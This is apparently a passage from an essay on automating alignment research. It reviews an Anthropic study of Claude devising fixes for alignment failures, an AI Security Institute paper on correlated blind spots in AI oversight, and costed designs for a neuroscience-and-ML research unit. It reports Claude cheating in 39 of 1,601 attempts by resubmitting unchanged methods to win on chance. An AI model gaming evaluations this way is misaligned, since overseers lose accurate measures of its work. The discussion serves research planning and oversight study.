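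In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude's best methods improved behaviour on all ten failures, on tests that Claude hadn't seen and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They offered ideas for seven of the failures, and Claude beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. Each copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, so five copies working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the processors, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

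The contest favored Claude, because the researchers had one attempt each and never saw a result, while Claude's figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. They also caught Claude cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. Anthropic's blog presented the study under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better, because people had already named each failure and built tests for it.

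*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the general case for caution. It focuses on tasks that have no clear test and on which human judgement is unreliable, such as deciding whether a measurement is evidence about the property we care about, or combining pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose three safety tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time, but if they all fail for the same reason, the figure is 10%. Copies of one AI system are likely to share their blind spots, and training them to please human reviewers may leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers don't notice.

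Judging whether a signal in a model really corresponds to one in a brain is this kind of task. That seems a good reason to involve people who know both fields, but Bowkis and colleagues think that human judgement is flawed on these tasks too, so expertise in both might only make someone less wrong. A reviewer who knows how often promising correlations in neuroscience have come to nothing would still be useful.

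Automation also threatens the skill that the Gatsby Unit taught. A language model that has read the literature of both fields might need only an afternoon to make a connection like the one between TD learning and dopamine. So far, Claude has mostly reused existing ideas. On flattery, 98% of its attempts were variations on one approach from the literature, and on power seeking 95% used another. When the researchers accepted only unusual proposals, Claude produced ideas that an AI judge rated as more novel than the human ones. The resulting method did much better than the usual one in open-ended tests of power seeking, but worse in those of flattery. Better instructions may therefore be able to make Claude more original.

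Automation can't easily speed up the work with brains. Someone still has to train the animals or put volunteers in a scanner, and Schultz took years to find out which experiment to run. Jan Kirchner, one of the three people who wrote the automated-researcher study, came to alignment from neuroscience, so at least one person with that background is already deciding what automated researchers should work on. If they arrive on OpenAI's schedule, people with that background will be needed more in 2028 than in 2031.

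### What a unit would cost

The Gatsby Unit's first grant was £1 million a year for about 23 researchers and three support staff. Britain's Consumer Prices Index has roughly doubled since 1998, so the same grant would now be about £2 million a year, or £87,000 per researcher. But that estimate adjusts only for household prices, and it leaves out experiments on large language models, which the unit had no reason to budget for in 1998.

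The fuller estimate in the table uses round guesses, not official pay scales, for yearly staff costs: £120,000 for a university faculty member, £65,000 for a postdoc, £40,000 for a student including fees, and £55,000 for a member of support staff. For computing, the lower rate is what MATS gives its fellows ($24,000 for up to 12 weeks, or about £77,000 over a year), and the higher rate is what Anthropic gives its fellows ($15,000 a month, or about £133,000 a year). The middle column uses an Anthropic fellow's stipend, about £148,000 a year, as the pay for faculty and postdocs.

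| Yearly cost | Gatsby-sized unit, university pay | Gatsby-sized unit, fellowship pay | Retraining postdocs, university pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 4 × £120,000 = £480,000 | 4 × £148,000 = £592,000 | 2 × £120,000 = £240,000 |
| Postdocs | 7 × £65,000 = £455,000 | 7 × £148,000 = £1,036,000 | 8 × £65,000 = £520,000 |
| Students | 12 × £40,000 = £480,000 | 12 × £40,000 = £480,000 | None |
| Support staff | 3 × £55,000 = £165,000 | 3 × £55,000 = £165,000 | 1 × £55,000 = £55,000 |
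| Rooms, travel and visitors, at 25% of staff and students | £395,000 | £568,000 | £204,000 |
| Computing | 23 × £77,000 = £1,771,000 | 23 × £133,000 = £3,059,000 | 10 × £77,000 = £770,000 |
| Total | £3.7 million | £5.9 million | £1.8 million |

The first column comes to £1.98 million without computing, which is close to the old grant after inflation, and computing nearly doubles it. A unit could save much of the computing cost by using the National Deep Inference Fabric, or by giving large computing allowances only to the people who work on large models. None of the columns includes a laboratory for recording from animals, so each design would rely on other people's data, as Salk did. Over ten years, a Gatsby-sized unit would cost between £37 million and £59 million at today's prices.

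The design in the last column is closer to what happened at Salk. It would bring together four postdocs from neuroscience and four from machine learning for two years, at a cost of £3.6 million. Montague and Dayan can have shared Sejnowski's laboratory for about two years at most. If both designs started in autumn 2027, these eight postdocs would finish in 2029. The Gatsby-sized unit, with three doctoral students graduating a year, would reach its eighth graduate in 2033, after spending about £22 million at university pay. The unit would also have trained postdocs and done a good deal of research by then, so this comparison favours the smaller design.

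The smaller design also depends on training that others have already paid for, as Salk did with Dayan and Montague. Two years is enough for people like them to learn from each other, but probably not enough to teach a biologist the mathematics that Gatsby students knew before they applied, so the organisers would have to choose people who already had part of the training they needed. They would not have to design a degree, so they could start as soon as they had hired the group. If they started by early 2027, the group would have had about a year together by OpenAI's date. The organisers would also find out fairly cheaply whether anyone can discover a quantity worth sharing, before a funder committed to ten years.
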